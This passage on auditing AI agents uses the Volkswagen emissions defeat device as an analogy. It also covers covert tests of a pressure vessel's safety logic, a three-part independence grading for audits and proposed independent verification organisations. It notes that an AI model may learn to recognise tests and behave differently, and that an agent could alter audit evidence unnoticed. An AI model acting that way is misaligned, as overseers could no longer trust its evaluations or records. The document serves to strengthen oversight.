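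The official pollution test took place in a laboratory, with the car's wheels turning on rollers, and followed a known pattern. The EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, lists steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure among the signals the software used to detect the test. A car that speeds up and slows down for twenty minutes without its steering wheel moving is probably on rollers.

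Road tests produced the evidence that exposed the cars. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) used portable instruments to measure the exhaust as the cars drove ordinary routes. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. Two of the three cars also went through tests on rollers at the California regulator's laboratory, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, so the laboratory and road results could be compared.

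The road tests showed the pollution but not its cause. Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015. The EPA announced a week after its first violation notice that it would add defeat-device screening to its checks.

Testing two Volkswagens was enough to raise the alarm because their excess emissions were large and cars of the same model run largely the same software. A flaw shared by every copy of a product is dangerous, but an auditor can find it with a small sample. The university's project award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

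Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Outsiders can catch both by measuring how the system performs in normal use. This is harder with a shut-off valve, which may not have to act for years, than with a car's emissions controls, which should work whenever the engine runs.

An auditor of the pressure vessel could instead create conditions that the logic unit can't distinguish from a real demand. During a planned shutdown, operators could let the actual pressure rise to 91 bar, just above the 90-bar limit, without signaling to the logic unit that a test is under way. If the vessel is rated for 100 bar and its relief valve has just passed a test, the risk should be small. It is still greater than the risk of sending a false signal, so a plant might do this once every few years and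 rely on simpler tests in between.

### Grading the independence of an audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose giving an audit of an AI agent three grades for independence, each from 0 to 3, instead of a single "independent" label.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the agent share | What could happen to the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | The agent could change it |
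| 1 | Another team under the same management | Some tools or hosting, but not the same version of the model | The plant or the vendor could change it |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The vendor could invent a record before anyone stored its digest |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays | No component that learned from data | Only an attack on the secure hardware would go unnoticed |

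The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the pressure vessel's auditor, but the auditor uses the vendor's model to read the vendor's account of events, the grade is 0. A technician who measures the valve with a stopwatch and a separate gauge would get a 3 in the middle column because the technician shares no learned component with the agent.

The auditor must list the agent's tools and permissions, trace who pays and instructs each party, identify the models on both sides, and grade the records that the conclusion depends on. The auditor also tests the agent's behaviour, for example with planted attacks. A named person, not an AI system, must then sign the opinion. The report gives all three grades, and the middle grade can't be higher than 1 if the vendor won't disclose which model it uses.

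Reviewers who share components tend to miss the same faults. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 5.5% do when the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Those judges rated texts, so the figure may differ for audits.

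Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculated how many of the faults that an agent missed would be reported under different kinds of audit. An internal team using a second agent from the same model family to read the vendor's logs would report 5.9% of them in two classes of fault and none in the other two. An outside firm using the same model family with tamper-evident records would report 8.9% in its worst class. An internal team using different models, fixed-rule checks and attested records would report 51.6%. On these figures, using different tools and better evidence improves reporting more than hiring an outsider does.

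The figures come from assumptions, not real audits. For the internal team with a similar agent, Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that 90% of an agent's misses are shared and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other plausible values move the 5.9% anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%. They acknowledge that these rates are assumed and propose planting faults in test agents to measure the real ones. The Gujarat experiment is also a reason for caution about the ranking, because a package of changes that included who chose and paid the auditors made a large difference with ordinary instruments.

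The overall grade can also mislead. In the same calculation, an audit graded 2 in every column reports 45.8% of faults in its worst class, less than the 51.6% reported by the internal team, whose overall grade is only 1. Anyone comparing audits should look at all three grades.

Writing down three numbers takes almost no effort, but achieving high ones may require a second vendor's model, secure hardware and long-term storage of records. Ghanem and Al-Bander don't estimate what these would cost. Their calculation also leaves out the harm from false findings, so it will always favour more auditing.

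### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation is a licensed outside body that assesses whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues report that several US states passed laws in 2026 on these organisations or on similar audits. California will certify the organisations but doesn't require anyone to use one. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five. Illinois will require yearly outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. These laws mostly cover AI developers, and Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies that deploy AI need independent evaluations too.

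Their design resembles the Gujarat system. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators could not sell repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate, and their pay would not depend on the result.

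For the pressure vessel, the evaluator would first write a plan naming the software version, the tests and the evidence needed. If the vendor refused to hand over some of that evidence, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. The evaluator could also conclude that there was too little evidence for a finding, so the vendor could not pass by withholding data. Any finding would apply only to that version of the software in that use.

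Kalkar and colleagues support the design mainly with comparisons to other industries. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their securities to whichever credit rating agency would give them the top rating. US drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their products but don't choose the reviewer. These examples make the funding plan plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI systems. The Gujarat experiment is probably the closest evidence. Some of the authors work for organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation and could benefit from a compulsory fund.

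The plan needs many new institutions, including the fund administrator, a body to license evaluators and another to certify their staff. Kalkar and colleagues give no price per evaluation. One of their models for independent funding is the board that reviews Meta's content decisions. It started with $130 million for six years, but it does very different work.

Frequent updates would add to the cost. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies average about two months between model releases. A plant that installed every release would be on its sixth new version by its next yearly audit, so it would have to pay for more audits or keep the version the evaluator had tested.
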